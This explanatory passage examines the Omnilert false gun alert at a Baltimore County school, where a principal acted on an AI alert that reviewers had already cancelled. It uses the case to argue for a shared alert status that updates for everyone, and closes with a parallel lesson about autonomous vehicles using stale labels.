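Even a quick and correct review is useless if it does not reach the people who act on the alert. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Omnilert's own staff checked the image and forwarded it, The Baltimore Banner reported. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

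| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Officers with guns drawn approached and detained four students but found no weapon. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline places it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

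The software made an error and the reviewers corrected it, but the principal acted on the original alert. The error was not a label flip, because none of these accounts describes the software changing its label.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the school grounds.

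The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that everyone who received the original alert got an automatic cancellation notice, and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of that alert more than ten minutes later. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are correct, the officer received an image that could not update to show the cancellation.

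Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but sending a notice does not ensure this. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app, where everyone sees the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. In nearby Charles County, only the security team receives the alerts. This reduces the risk that someone acts on a canceled alert, but a real warning could go unanswered if the team is unavailable.

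A safer design would keep one shared record for each alert and require whoever calls the police to check the alert's current status first. Likewise, in a car, the detector's correction from "other" to "pedestrian" has no effect if the path predictor still uses a stored copy of the old label. A tester can check for this by changing a label or cancelling a flag during a simulated drive and measuring how long each part of the system keeps using the old information.
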